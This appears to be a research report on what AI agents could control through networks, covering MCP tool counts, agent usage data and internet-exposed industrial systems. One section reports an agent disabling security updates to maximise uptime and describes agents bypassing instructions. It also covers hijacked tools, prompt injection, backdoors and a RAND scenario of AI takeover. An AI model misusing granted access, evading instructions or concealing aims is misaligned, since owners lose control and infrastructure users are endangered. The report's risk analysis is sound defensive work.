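# What AI agents could operate over networks: industrial control, logistics, finance and communications

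## How a software command comes to change something in the world

A control surface is a point where a software command changes something outside the software. Examples include a water main valve that a computer can open, a bank's payment system, a warehouse's order queue, and the part of a phone network that delivers text messages. People have operated control surfaces through computers for decades, and AI agents can now operate some of them too. How many they could operate depends on a chain of equipment, passwords and permissions that has little to do with AI.

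An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools, which are functions that read from or change an outside system. A language model can draft a letter or recommend a share, while an agent with the right tools can send the letter or buy the share (Stein, 2026, *How are AI agents used?*). Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, calls the set of actions open to an agent its action space and argues that the agent's tools define this space.

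The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common open standard for offering tools to agents. Many tools work through an application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to send requests to another. A program might request a forecast through a weather service's API or a transfer through a bank's API. Only the transfer changes something in the world. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes the same distinction in its call for evidence, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which covers agents whose actions affect "external state", defined as "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself".

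A command to change something physical usually passes through an industrial control system, the computers and networks that run a process such as water treatment or power supply. Engineers also call this operational technology, though strictly that term also covers building heating and electronic door locks. Close to the machinery, a small industrial computer called a controller (often a programmable logic controller, or PLC) drives equipment such as pumps and valves. Some commands go directly to the machinery, while others stop at a human gate, a step that a person must approve or carry out.

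### From a screen in town to a pump on a hill

Water utilities control equipment remotely because they have a lot of it spread over a wide area. WaterWorld's *Optimizing Operations* describes the utility that serves Albuquerque, where staff operate nearly 60 wells, nearly 50 pump stations and almost 70 storage reservoirs through one control system linked by radio. This kind of system is usually called SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition. The remote sites can be in the same building as the central computer or, according to a fact sheet from the National Drinking Water Clearinghouse, "as far away as across the country".

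Suppose the water level in a hilltop tank is falling on a hot evening. An operator in town sees this on a screen, which engineers call a human-machine interface, and wants the station that feeds the tank to pump more. According to *Control Equipment*, a University of Kentucky description of water network hardware, pumps at a typical station run at a fixed speed. To increase output, the operator therefore selects another pump on the screen and clicks to start it.

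The click goes to a control server at the utility's control centre, which sends a message over the network link, in this case a radio channel. The controller at the station receives the message and closes a low-voltage circuit. That circuit operates heavy switchgear, which feeds power to the motor that turns the pump.

A contact on the switchgear then signals back that the motor circuit has engaged, while sensors on the pipe measure flow and pressure and turn each into a small electric current that rises with the reading. The flow sensor is needed to show that water is moving, because the contact shows only that the command reached the switchgear. Either signal may not reach the screen at once, because the control server typically requests data from each site at set intervals. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples.

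Often the operator changes a set point, the target value the controller is meant to hold, rather than picking a pump. The controller compares the sensor's reading with the target, adjusts the equipment, then reads the sensor again and repeats the process. Engineers call this a control loop, and according to NIST one cycle can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. So whoever gives orders from the top of the system can specify a result and leave the details to the controller on site.

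An AI agent doing the operator's job does not need the screen. It calls a tool, which sends a request through an API to the control server. From there, the command passes through the same radio channel, controller and switchgear as an operator's command would, and the motor responds the same way to either. This is one reason why CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and partner agencies in several countries want AI decisions logged under an identity distinct from those of staff and ordinary machines.

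The agent in the chair is an illustration, and CISA's guidance suggests that such an arrangement is unusual. The guidance divides a plant into layers, from field sensors at the bottom to the business network at the top. Language models typically work in the business layers, possibly on data exported from the plant. The AI used closer to the machinery is mostly narrower predictive models that detect early signs of a fault or estimate when a generator will need maintenance.

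### Five questions to ask of any control surface

Several separate things had to go right before water moved, and any of them could have failed while the others held. They turn into five questions, which apply as well to a payment or a shipment as to a pump:

1. Is there a connection?
2. Who holds the credentials?
3. What are they permitted to do?
4. Does the command have the intended effect?
5. How long does the effect last before someone reverses it?

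A utility that maps only the radio link to a pumping station can miss other routes to its equipment. NIST notes that remote sites often have another connection that lets staff diagnose and repair equipment from a distance. In one of its worked examples, the company's office network has access to every control centre.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a person or program uses to prove its identity. The operator has a set, and a maintenance contractor may have another. An AI agent may need credentials even for a service on the public internet. Stein points out that ChatGPT can open someone's Google Drive only if that person switches on a dedicated Drive tool, gives it a browser and a login, or gives it the ability to run code along with the necessary tokens.

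Permission is narrower than access, so an account that can read the tank level may not be able to start the pump. Six national cyber agencies, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. Most of their examples of excessive privileges are mundane, such as a calendar assistant that can see everybody's meetings or an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also warn about systems that check permission only at start-up and keep relying on the result after circumstances have changed. Permission can also depend on human approval, as when an agent may propose starting the pump but only a person can confirm it.

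A pumping station can be connected to a network and still not respond to commands sent over it. A typical station has a panel with a switch that can be set to local or remote. In the remote position, the controller runs the pump and the panel's buttons do nothing. In the local position, the buttons work and the switch locks the controller out, but the controller still reports flow, pressure and the switch's position to the control centre. If a technician on site has set the switch to local, an operator in town with a working link, a valid login and full permission can see the station's readings but cannot start any of its pumps.

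A live connection may give little control for other reasons too. Some systems only monitor. NIST describes installations where the sensors have no direct connection to any machinery, and a person reads the measurement and decides what to do, for instance switching on extra cooling when a server room gets hot. The University of Kentucky describes control valves geared so low that a full movement can take ten minutes, which protects the pipes from pressure surges but also means that no command can shut the valve suddenly. In more dangerous processes, typically at chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites, a separate safety system brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit, whatever the main controls command. Safety systems traditionally had no link to the main controls, but NIST notes that some modern ones communicate with them, so their independence needs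 to be checked at each site.

People are most likely to overlook how long a command's effects last. A pump running unnecessarily wastes electricity, and may overfill a tank, until someone notices on the screen and stops it. If the link has failed in the meantime, someone may have to drive to the station to stop it. Motorised valves of the kind the University of Kentucky describes hold their last position when communication fails. This is safer than a valve that moves unpredictably, but it leaves the last command in force until the link returns or somebody arrives.

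Outside industry, actions vary even more in how easily they can be undone. An agent's edit to a document may take seconds to undo, whereas a transfer of cryptocurrency can, as Stein notes, do immediate and irreversible damage. How well anyone can undo agents' actions in practice is unsettled. In a January 2026 call for evidence, NIST asked companies and researchers about the "state of applied use" of "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" for unwanted actions.

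### Three degrees of connection

A control surface is exposed if it answers connections from anywhere on the public internet. Most of the headline numbers measure exposure because it is the easiest condition to measure from outside. Someone who can connect to an exposed device may still be unable to control it, because the device may require a password or provide readings without accepting commands.

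A larger and less well-defined group of systems is reachable only through some other network, such as the company's own or a supplier's cloud service. The remote stations on Albuquerque's radio channel, for example, take commands from the control centre over a dedicated, licensed frequency and need no public internet address. A machine that regularly contacts its manufacturer's servers may also take instructions from them. CISA notes in its guidance that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to function, and it advises buyers to ask whether a product can run on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud. A scan of the public internet can miss such equipment entirely, so counts of exposed systems are a poor guide to how many are reachable.

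Isolated systems take no commands from outside networks. Some have an air gap, meaning they have no network connection to the outside. Others have a one-way gateway that lets data out but physically lets nothing in, so head office can monitor a plant in detail but cannot send commands to its systems.

*Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies, describes industrial systems as "more interconnected than ever" and gives commercial reasons: efficiency, live data analysis, maintenance before things break, and remote monitoring and administration. None of these reasons requires an AI agent, but an agent with an engineer's credentials could use a link built to let the engineer adjust a pump from home.

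### How an agent comes to act

The simplest way for an agent to operate a control surface is with the owner's permission. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a fictional organisation that uses an agent to handle purchasing approvals and messages to suppliers. For convenience, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. The agent does not need to break in, because the owner has supplied the connection, the credentials and the permission. The only remaining questions are whether the agent's actions have the intended effect and how quickly someone can reverse them.

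A second possibility is that the agent goes beyond the access it was given, by using a credential nobody meant it to have or by getting round a rule meant to stop it. The six agencies say that agents based on language models "may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives". In one of their examples, though, an agent told to maximise the time a system stays running turns off security updates because they cause restarts. Such an agent may need no new access. Its owner authorised the access but would have strongly objected to how the agent used it, so it seems more accurate to call this a misuse of granted access than an escape from it. Stronger access controls stop an agent from gaining access it wasn't given, but they don't stop it from misusing access it already has. To address that problem, the owner has to give the agent fewer permissions or require a person to approve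 consequential actions.

Alternatively, an attacker may direct the agent. In the purchasing example, an intruder takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on and gains the agent's privileges, including the power to alter contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action in them. Attackers can also plant instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page (prompt injection), or build a hidden behaviour into the model beforehand. Stein cites real cases in which criminals manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. An attacker may instead run their own agent, which starts with no credentials at the target and has to get past every barrier a human intruder would face, whereas a hijacked agent already has the access its owner gave it.

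In all three cases, the harm an agent can do depends on what its access lets it change, which is why the agencies' advice is so restrictive. In the introduction to their document, they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but also report that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. It seems unlikely that all organisations using agents in those sectors are following the advice.

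Researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI care about this because an AI system with bad aims is much less dangerous if it can't act on the world. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, described in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* what his team thought an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt that objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going once there were no humans left to support it. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. They considered only extinction, having set aside global catastrophe and the collapse of society as too easy a standard, so an AI might do enormous damage with much less control than their scenarios required.

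## The tools that let AI agents act

Developers increasingly package agents' tools using a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024 and donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026, *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*). Developers publish many MCP tools openly, so researchers can count them, sort them by what they do and estimate which ones people install.

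### From a request to a call

A developer who wants agents to use a service writes an MCP server, a small program that sits between the agent and the service. Stein compares it to a universal plug. One server might give access to a calendar and another to a cryptocurrency wallet, and any compatible agent can use either.

When someone tells an agent to email a supplier, the application that runs the agent, known as the host, first requests a list of tools from each connected server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a specification of the inputs it needs (here a recipient, a subject and a message) and usually a description in ordinary language. The host gives the list and the user's request to the language model, which picks a tool and writes the inputs. The host then sends the call to the server, which carries it out, typically through the email provider's API, and returns the result.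 The model reads the result and either calls another tool or replies to the user. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) describe the same sequence in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*.

Every call passes through the host, so the host is an obvious place to require human approval. MCP leaves this to whoever builds the host. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) studied 1,723 MCP applications for *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* and write that developers have no conventions to follow for human oversight. A server can label its tools as read-only or destructive, which would help a host decide which calls to hold back, but the labels are optional. Afsar (2026) tested a random sample of servers for *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* and found that 58.8% of the tools on the working servers had no such labels.

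MCP servers mostly make existing software controls easier for an agent to use, and rarely add new ones. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a study by Mastouri and colleagues of 116 official servers, 89% of which relied wholly or partly on an API that already existed. Those servers offered a median of only 19% of the available operations.

### What 177,436 tools do

Stein's study, published in March 2026, is the most detailed account of what these tools are for. Stein searched GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. To narrow these down, Stein removed duplicates, entries without clearly defined tools and projects that no GitHub user had starred, and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to filter out documentation and unrelated code. This left 19,388 verified servers with 177,436 tools, covering November 2024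 to February 2026. Stein counted a server as verified if the project's documentation described a real server, which does not show that the server runs.

The same model then sorted the tools into three types:

- Perception tools read data, for example by searching for concert tickets.
- Reasoning tools analyse or plan.
- Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

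Action tools are the closest match to control surfaces, but the category also includes edits to files on the user's own computer.

To check the classifier, Stein recruited 14 people with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning. Each labelled 100 items without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on the type of tool and 78% on the field of work it served. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among raters that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.7 for the type of tool but only about 0.3 for the field of work, so the labels for type (perception, reasoning or action) are more dependable. An error rate of one in five matters when looking at a single tool, but it could not easily produce a large trend unless the errors changed over time.

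Stein found that action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They made up a smaller share of the tools developers had published, at 36%, while 51% were perception tools, which look things up, and 13% were reasoning tools. The number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, and monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million.

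Registered companies such as PayPal, Stripe and Google published only 8,469 of the tools, but their servers accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Many of these servers connect agents to the publishing company's own service. Among company servers, the share of downloads that went to action tools rose even further, from 21% to 71%.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service came next, with 18% of tools and 5% of downloads. Stein counted only 664 tools for industrial and agricultural processes, 199 for energy and 1,358 for transport and logistics, together about 1.3% of the total. Some of these tools probably don't change anything, because the categories are based on field of work and include tools that only read data.

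Stein estimated the stakes using a US Department of Labor survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Finance was the exception, with more tools for high-stakes jobs than the overall pattern predicted. Elsewhere, Stein found a few servers for consequential work, including medication management, tax filing and drone navigation. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools tended to handle less risky parts of the job. For example, medical tools could process images but could not authorise a prescription.

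AI also helps write the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026, counting any trace in a project's records, such as a line crediting a coding agent, a settings file for one or a contribution from a bot account. This method misses code that a programmer copied from a chatbot, so some of the rise may reflect a move from chatbots to agents that leave these traces. It also can't distinguish servers written almost entirely by an agent from those where an agent helped with a few lines. Even so, programmers' time seems to be becoming less of a limit on how many services agents can use. Stein notes that counting public tools will stop being useful if agents start building their own as they need them.

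### Why general-purpose tools matter most

A narrow-purpose tool works in one defined setting, such as a single company's API, while a general-purpose tool works in an open one and might control a web browser, move a computer's mouse or run any code the agent writes. General-purpose tools made up only 14.3% of the tools in Stein's collection but 45.4% of downloads, and their share of downloads grew from 41% to 50% over the period. Tools that let agents act accounted for 94% of general-purpose downloads, whereas perception tools were overwhelmingly narrow-purpose.

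A browser tool loads a web page and returns its contents to the model. The model chooses a button or text box, a second call clicks or types, and the tool returns the changed page. By repeating these steps, an agent can work through an online form much as a person would. The page's owner does not have to build an API or an MCP server. An agent can therefore operate any web page made for people, such as a supplier's order form or the settings page of a building's heating system, though it still needs a login wherever a person would.

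Counts of specialised tools are therefore a poor guide to what agents could operate in a given sector. An agent with a browser is not limited to the 199 energy tools, because it can use any energy company's website that it can log in to. Stein concedes that if the move to general-purpose tools continues, researchers will learn less about particular sectors by tracking tools.

General-purpose tools are also harder to govern. A tool for transferring cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, and an owner who dislikes the risk can block it. Blocking a browser tool would stop the agent from ordering the wrong goods, but it would also stop it from checking the weather. A person could instead review individual calls, but Stein expects this to become arduous as general-purpose tools spread. Websites also cannot easily tell an agent from a human visitor.

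The exact percentages are less reliable than the argument. Human raters agreed with the classifier on generality only 72% of the time, the lowest agreement of the three checks. Stein also gave every tool on a server the same label. Downloads were concentrated in a few servers across the two software registries in the study, with 13 servers accounting for 79% of npm downloads and another 13 for 43% of PyPI downloads. A few popular browser and computer-control servers could therefore produce much of the trend, and one misclassified server could shift it noticeably.

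### What downloads leave out

Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures, and a download records an installation rather than use. A coding agent that starts on a new virtual machine each time may install the same server at every start and never call it, while someone who installs a server once and uses it daily for a year counts once. To estimate tool use from server downloads, Stein assumed that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. A server that divides its work among many action tools therefore adds more to the action share than one that does the same work with a single tool.

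Agents also use action tools for reading. Stein's scheme counts command-line tools as action tools because they can run almost any command. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes a system that makes coding agents state the purpose of each call. In its tests, two models made 3,714 command-line calls over 400 runs and declared 96.3% of them read-only. When file edits were included, about 30% of all calls changed something. These were coding tasks, but the results are a good reason not to treat the 65% figure as the share of agents' activity that changes the world.

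Developers are over-represented because they are the most likely to install a server from a software registry. Stein checked this against usage counts from Smithery, which also include servers that run on someone else's computers. IT tools made up about 80% of use there, compared with 90% of downloads. Neither figure covers tools that companies build for their own staff and never publish. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, companies' internal use of MCP servers outpaces public use.

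Download counts also miss servers that suppliers host themselves, which nobody has to download. Afsar scanned the official MCP registry twice in the summer of 2026 and found that servers available only as hosted services had grown from 42.6% to 49.7% of entries in 39 days. If that continues, download counts will cover a shrinking share of the servers agents use.

Counts of published tools, by contrast, overstate what agents can use, because many published servers do not work. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from those that should run on a user's own machine and tried to start each one once. Of these, 48.8% responded properly, 13.3% needed credentials, and 37.5% failed. Some of the failed servers might have started on a second attempt, but a large part of the published total seems to be abandoned or broken.

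Public tools are still an early sign of what ordinary users will get. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their own chatbots in April and August 2025.

### Larger counts and what they measure

Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) describes a much larger collection, which the AI company assembled in May 2026 from seven public directories. It contains 696,291 tools from 123,069 server listings. That is almost four times as many tools as in Stein's collection, three months after Stein's last snapshot, but the two totals do not give a growth rate because the collections used different sources and filters. Stein used GitHub and one directory and dropped every project without a star. Many of the extra tools in Cohere's collection may have existed in February, in directories Stein did not search or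 in projects that Stein's filters removed.

In October 2026 Tang and colleagues reported a third collection, with 1,328,233 tools and 124,267 unique servers from 17 marketplaces. It has almost exactly as many servers as Cohere's collection but nearly twice as many tools. Cohere recorded the tools described in each server's listing, whereas Tang and colleagues ran software over the source code to find tools that the listings left out. Some of the difference may reflect real growth between May and October, but the near-identical number of servers suggests that most of it comes from how the tools were found.

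Repeated counts that use the same method are better evidence of growth. The official registry that Afsar scanned grew by 46% between 14 July and 22 August 2026, from 16,548 servers to 24,135. Chidambaram and colleagues collected 33,319 reasonably active GitHub projects that involve MCP, and almost half of them dated from between January and mid-June 2026. New projects peaked at 4,026 in March. The apparent fall afterwards probably reflects the selection rules, because the newest projects had had little time to attract the required stars, contributors or changes.

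Many tools do the same thing, so the number of tools overstates how many different things agents can do. Tang and colleagues grouped tools by function, and the 953,172 they could place fell into 58,915 capabilities. For instance, 18 separate tools send a message through Gmail, and about three-quarters of all tools had at least 20 equivalents. Tang and colleagues also put only 15% of tools in software development, while Stein put 67% in software and IT. The difference probably comes from how they categorized tools rather than from agents moving away from programming. Tang and colleagues have separate categories for infrastructure, data, security and the web, much of which Stein would count as IT.

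Cohere applied a stricter test, using a language model to judge whether each tool could carry out a whole task from the US government's database of occupations. Only 2.6% could, and 419 of 923 occupations had no such tools. Cohere treats the 2.6% as a minimum because its data leave out private tools. Most of the other tools do part of a task, help run agents or combine parts of several tasks. These findings matter for predicting which jobs agents will take over, but they are less reassuring about control surfaces. Starting a pump is a small part of a water operator's job, but an agent that could do only that could still overfill a tank.

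All of these researchers counted tools that agents could use, while Censys (2026), a company that scans the internet, counted internet addresses where AI software is exposed. It found 43 kinds of AI software at about 183,000 addresses in October 2025 and at more than 294,000 some nine months later, a rise of about 60%. This software includes MCP servers, but also programs for running language models, which may not be able to act on anything. If an exposed MCP server accepts calls without a password, anyone's agent can use its tools.

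### What agents do with their tools

Companies that run models or services can observe agents' tool calls directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API. Software engineering made up nearly half, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. About 0.8% of the actions, or some 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these judgements from limited context, and sampling individual calls gives more weight to agents that take many small steps, such as coding agents.

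*AgentLogs* (2026) covers 28.5 million tool calls by coding agents working on GitHub. File operations made up 39.9% of the calls and command-line use 37.4%. Browser use falls within a remainder of less than 3%, but it is prominent in Stein's downloads. The difference arises partly because nearly all the *AgentLogs* calls came from one product, GitHub's Copilot agent, which is mainly used to change code.

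People increasingly use these tools for work other than programming. Atlassian, which makes software for managing projects and documents, reports more than five million calls to its MCP server every working day. Nearly a third of these calls create or change something, such as a task or its status, and 44% of the users work outside software teams. The figures come from a promotional post, but they measure actual use. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who are not software developers.

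There is much less evidence of agents moving physical equipment. One group of calls in Anthropic's sample involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude rated these calls 4.8 for risk, among the highest in the sample, but only 2.9 for autonomy, meaning the agents appeared to be following fairly explicit instructions. Anthropic could not tell whether any containers moved, because some of the calls it sees come from simulations.

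Scientists and engineers are at least experimenting with MCP. Among several hundred academic papers on it, Chidambaram and colleagues identified 22 about laboratories, including work with scientific instruments, and 42 about engineering and the environment, including energy and buildings. None of the 15 topics they found among GitHub projects concerned industrial equipment. However, a topic needed at least 200 projects to appear, and more than a quarter of projects fitted no topic, so the analysis could easily have missed smaller efforts. Companies that connect agents to their own machinery also have little reason to publish the tools, and none of these collections would include unpublished ones.

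## How many industrial control systems are exposed to the internet

Few companies publish the tools that connect agents to their machinery, but anyone with scanning software can check whether industrial equipment is reachable from the public internet. Several security companies scan for it continuously, and their recent totals range from roughly 100,000 to 180,000 exposed systems worldwide. The number seems to have changed little in the past two years.

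The two main series come from Censys, which also counts exposed AI software, and Bitsight, which rates organisations' security. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports about 134,000 exposed hosts in early 2026, up from about 129,000 in 2024, with 32% of the 2026 total in the United States. In *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, Umbelino (2026) reports that Bitsight found roughly 170,000 to 180,000 exposed addresses a month in 2025, depending on how many protocols it included.

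### From an address to a count

There are about 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the standard internet address system, few enough for a scanning company to try them all. Its software requests a connection at each address. If the connection is accepted, the software sends a short opening message in an industrial protocol, a format that controllers and control servers use to exchange readings and commands. If it receives a correct reply, it adds an entry to the company's database and records which network the address belongs to.

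*All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) counted a host only if it completed this exchange in at least one of 17 industrial protocols. Counting every host that accepted a connection on the channels those protocols normally use would have produced a total about 23 times as high. Nearly all the extra hosts were unrelated machines that happened to use the same channels.

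A host is whatever answers at one address, which may be a controller, a modem with a controller behind it, or a computer running an operator's screen. A service is one program answering on a host. A host can run several, so counting services can give a much higher total than counting hosts. In *427 or 4 Devices?*, Flare, another security company, reduced 113,269 service records to 65,287 addresses. The records came from three scanning platforms, so some of the reduction is probably due to different platforms finding the same equipment.

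Censys' *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024) counted services, more than 48,000 of them in the United States. Its total can't be compared directly with the 2026 figure of 134,000, which counts hosts. Comparing them suggests a fall of about 8%, but the number of hosts rose.

Both units only approximate the number of machines. Several controllers can share one address, so a survey may record them as one host. Overcounting is common on mobile networks, where a modem's address changes often and the same pump controller can appear several times in a month. Umbelino stopped using yearly totals to compare countries because these address changes could make the totals overstate how many devices were exposed at once. Bitsight's monthly totals reduce the problem but don't remove it. Censys reports an average number of hosts, which may be one reason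 its figure is lower.

### What counts as industrial

Bitsight found about 170,000 exposed addresses a month in 2025 using the 13 protocols it had followed through 2024. Adding two more protocols, one for backup power supplies and one for electricity grids, raised the total to around 180,000.

Counts of industrial devices exposed to the internet can depend heavily on how those devices are defined. Kopriva (2024), in *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*, compared three scanning services in April 2024 and got 61,700 devices from Shadowserver, 111,100 from Shodan and 237,200 from Censys. The Censys label included devices that used none of the common industrial protocols. When Kopriva restricted the search to several of the most common ones, the total dropped to 106,200. A week later, Mladenov and colleagues found about 140,000 hosts in Censys's raw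 data using their own set of 17 protocols. Censys's scans therefore produced three totals, the largest more than twice the smallest, mainly because each count used a different definition.

*Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) used Shodan and found 68,243 exposed devices on 15 protocols. Shodan's own total was just over 100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Up to 25% of Internet-Exposed ICS Are Honeypots*. Rodda and Mavroudis explain that Shodan offers no direct search for many industrial protocols, so they had to identify devices by other traits and could have missed some.

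National figures vary at least as much. Flare found 1,030 addresses in the United Kingdom, where Bitsight's monthly average was about 2,600.

### Decoys

Some of the devices in these counts are honeypots, decoys that imitate industrial equipment. Security companies and researchers set them up to see who tries to attack them. A good honeypot answers a scanner just as a real controller would.

Mladenov and colleagues found about 140,000 hosts in April 2024 and about 150,000 in January 2025. They suspected that about 15% of the hosts in April and 25% in January were decoys, with medium or high confidence in roughly two-thirds of these cases. Subtracting the suspected decoys leaves about 120,000 apparently real hosts in April and about 112,000 in January. This fall may not be real, because both January figures are rounded, but decoys seem to account for all of the growth in the total.

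Other researchers find fewer decoys. Censys explicitly labelled only 307 of the 106,200 hosts in Kopriva's narrower search as decoys, though Kopriva thought the true number was much higher. Emily Austin, a researcher at Censys, told SecurityWeek that the company typically sees a lower share than Mladenov and colleagues do. She suggested that this may be because Mladenov and colleagues treat the type of network as evidence, but she considered their approach "very reasonable and defensible". Their method classifies any host at a commercial hosting provider as a probable decoy, since there is little reason to put a factory controller there. It would therefore misclassify real control software that a company runs in a rented data centre.

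The researchers tested the method on two decoys of their own, and it identified both. They also asked several organisations about hosts on their networks. An energy company confirmed that one apparently real device was real, and a research network confirmed that four suspected decoys were indeed decoys set up by researchers. These checks are encouraging but too few to establish an error rate.

The main counts, side by side:

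| Source | Period | Unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 2024 | Services | Over 145,000 |
| Censys | 2024 | Hosts | About 129,000 |
| Censys | Early 2026 | Hosts | About 134,000 |
| Umbelino | 2025, monthly | Addresses, 13 protocols | About 170,000 |
| Umbelino | 2025, monthly | Addresses, 15 protocols | About 180,000 |
| Mladenov and colleagues | January 2025 | Addresses, 17 protocols | About 150,000, including suspected decoys |
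| Rodda and Mavroudis | 2025 | Devices, 15 protocols | 68,243 |

### Two years of very little growth

The totals depend heavily on method, so a change within one series is more informative than a difference between two series. Censys's count of hosts rose from 129,000 in 2024 to about 134,000 in early 2026, an increase of roughly 4%.

Even this modest growth is uncertain. In July 2026, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported a preliminary Censys figure of 138,000, which would have meant growth of 7%. In late August, Censys decided that some of these hosts were probably not real industrial devices and removed them. The 2024 figure stayed at about 129,000, so the correction eliminated almost half of the apparent growth. Censys's full report, released on 14 October 2026, still gives the corrected figure of roughly 134,000. More corrections of that size are possible. Censys's labels for suspicious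 hosts covered only 68.7% of the suspected decoys that Mladenov and colleagues listed. That left several thousand hosts in dispute, about as many as the two-year increase in Censys's count.

Bitsight's series also levelled off. Its 2024 data had pointed to more than 200,000 addresses a month, but the count peaked in January 2025 and stayed near 170,000 for the rest of the year. According to Kopriva, Shodan's total rose soon after May 2021 and then stayed around 100,000. SecurityWeek describes a slight downward trend over the past few years. One series rose slightly, one stayed flat and one fell slightly, so the safest conclusion is that the number of exposed systems has barely changed.

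Exposed AI software has grown much faster. Censys counted 164,088 addresses with exposed AI software in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63% (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). These figures come from the full Censys report and are somewhat lower than the company's earlier ones. There are now about twice as many addresses with exposed AI software as hosts with exposed industrial systems. The number of exposed control panels for OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent, rose from two in January 2026 to 85,478 in early April.

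People can install software like this in minutes, whereas Umbelino points out that industrial hardware may stay in service for 20 to 30 years. An owner who wants to take an old controller offline may also have to find another way to operate a remote site. Slow turnover helps explain why the number of exposed systems doesn't surge and why years of official warnings haven't reduced it much.

Exposure could be growing somewhat even if the count on industrial protocols is flat. Newer controllers often include a web server or send data directly to a cloud service, and Umbelino reports that the number of devices answering on these more ordinary protocols is slowly rising. Pogorelec writes that more than 80% of the hosts in Censys's count also run an ordinary IT service, but those hosts are counted because they also answer on an industrial protocol. A controller that answers only through a web page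 could be missing from the count.

### Why owners are hard to warn

About 70% of the hosts Censys counted are on consumer and mobile networks, a share that has held steady for two and a half years. Business networks account for perhaps 25% and cloud platforms for 5%, figures Cybersecurity Dive estimated from a chart.

Equipment on consumer and mobile networks is often industrial. Utilities and manufacturers have substations, pump houses and wells in places where a mobile connection is the best or only option. Engineers install cellular modems at these sites so staff can check them without driving there. If a modem has a public address and lets outside connections through, the site is exposed.

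A researcher who finds such a controller can look up who holds its address, but the registration record usually names the mobile carrier. The carrier does not run the equipment and has no authority over how the owner configures it. The utility may never hear about the problem unless the carrier passes on the researcher's warning. A single US carrier's mobile network accounts for 10% of all exposed industrial hosts and 27.5% of exposed operator screens, according to Pogorelec.

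Some owners don't know they have exposed devices. Censys cites a July 2026 alert that CISA issued in response to attacks on water systems. CISA warned that modems installed by staff, suppliers or contractors may be missing from an organisation's records and routine scans. Umbelino adds that an organisation can depend on a supplier's exposed device without knowing it.

Mladenov and colleagues tried to warn some owners. They emailed one of the largest energy providers in Northern Europe about a single device. The company confirmed that it had exposed the device by accident, and the national cyber response team helped resolve the problem. The researchers also told a Dutch internet provider about 246 systems on its network, and the provider replied that its security team would consider informing the customers. Four industrial plants in Germany never answered the warnings, and their controllers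 were still online 90 days later.

Finding the owner of an exposed system may not be enough to get it secured. At the German plants, the researchers knew whom to contact, but their messages may have gone to general mailboxes, or to people who didn't understand them or didn't think the matter urgent. A public authority may be more successful. Censys worked with the US Environmental Protection Agency to secure hundreds of exposed operator screens at water systems. Mladenov and colleagues have since started preparing lists for national response teams, because contacting every operator individually would be impractical.

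Umbelino wants internet providers to do more of this work. Unlike outside researchers, a provider knows which customer is using an address, even when the address changes every day. It could watch for industrial traffic and alert the customer. The Dutch provider's noncommittal reply suggests that many providers would need persuading, and they would bear the cost of contacting thousands of customers about equipment that isn't their responsibility.

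### Europe's falling share

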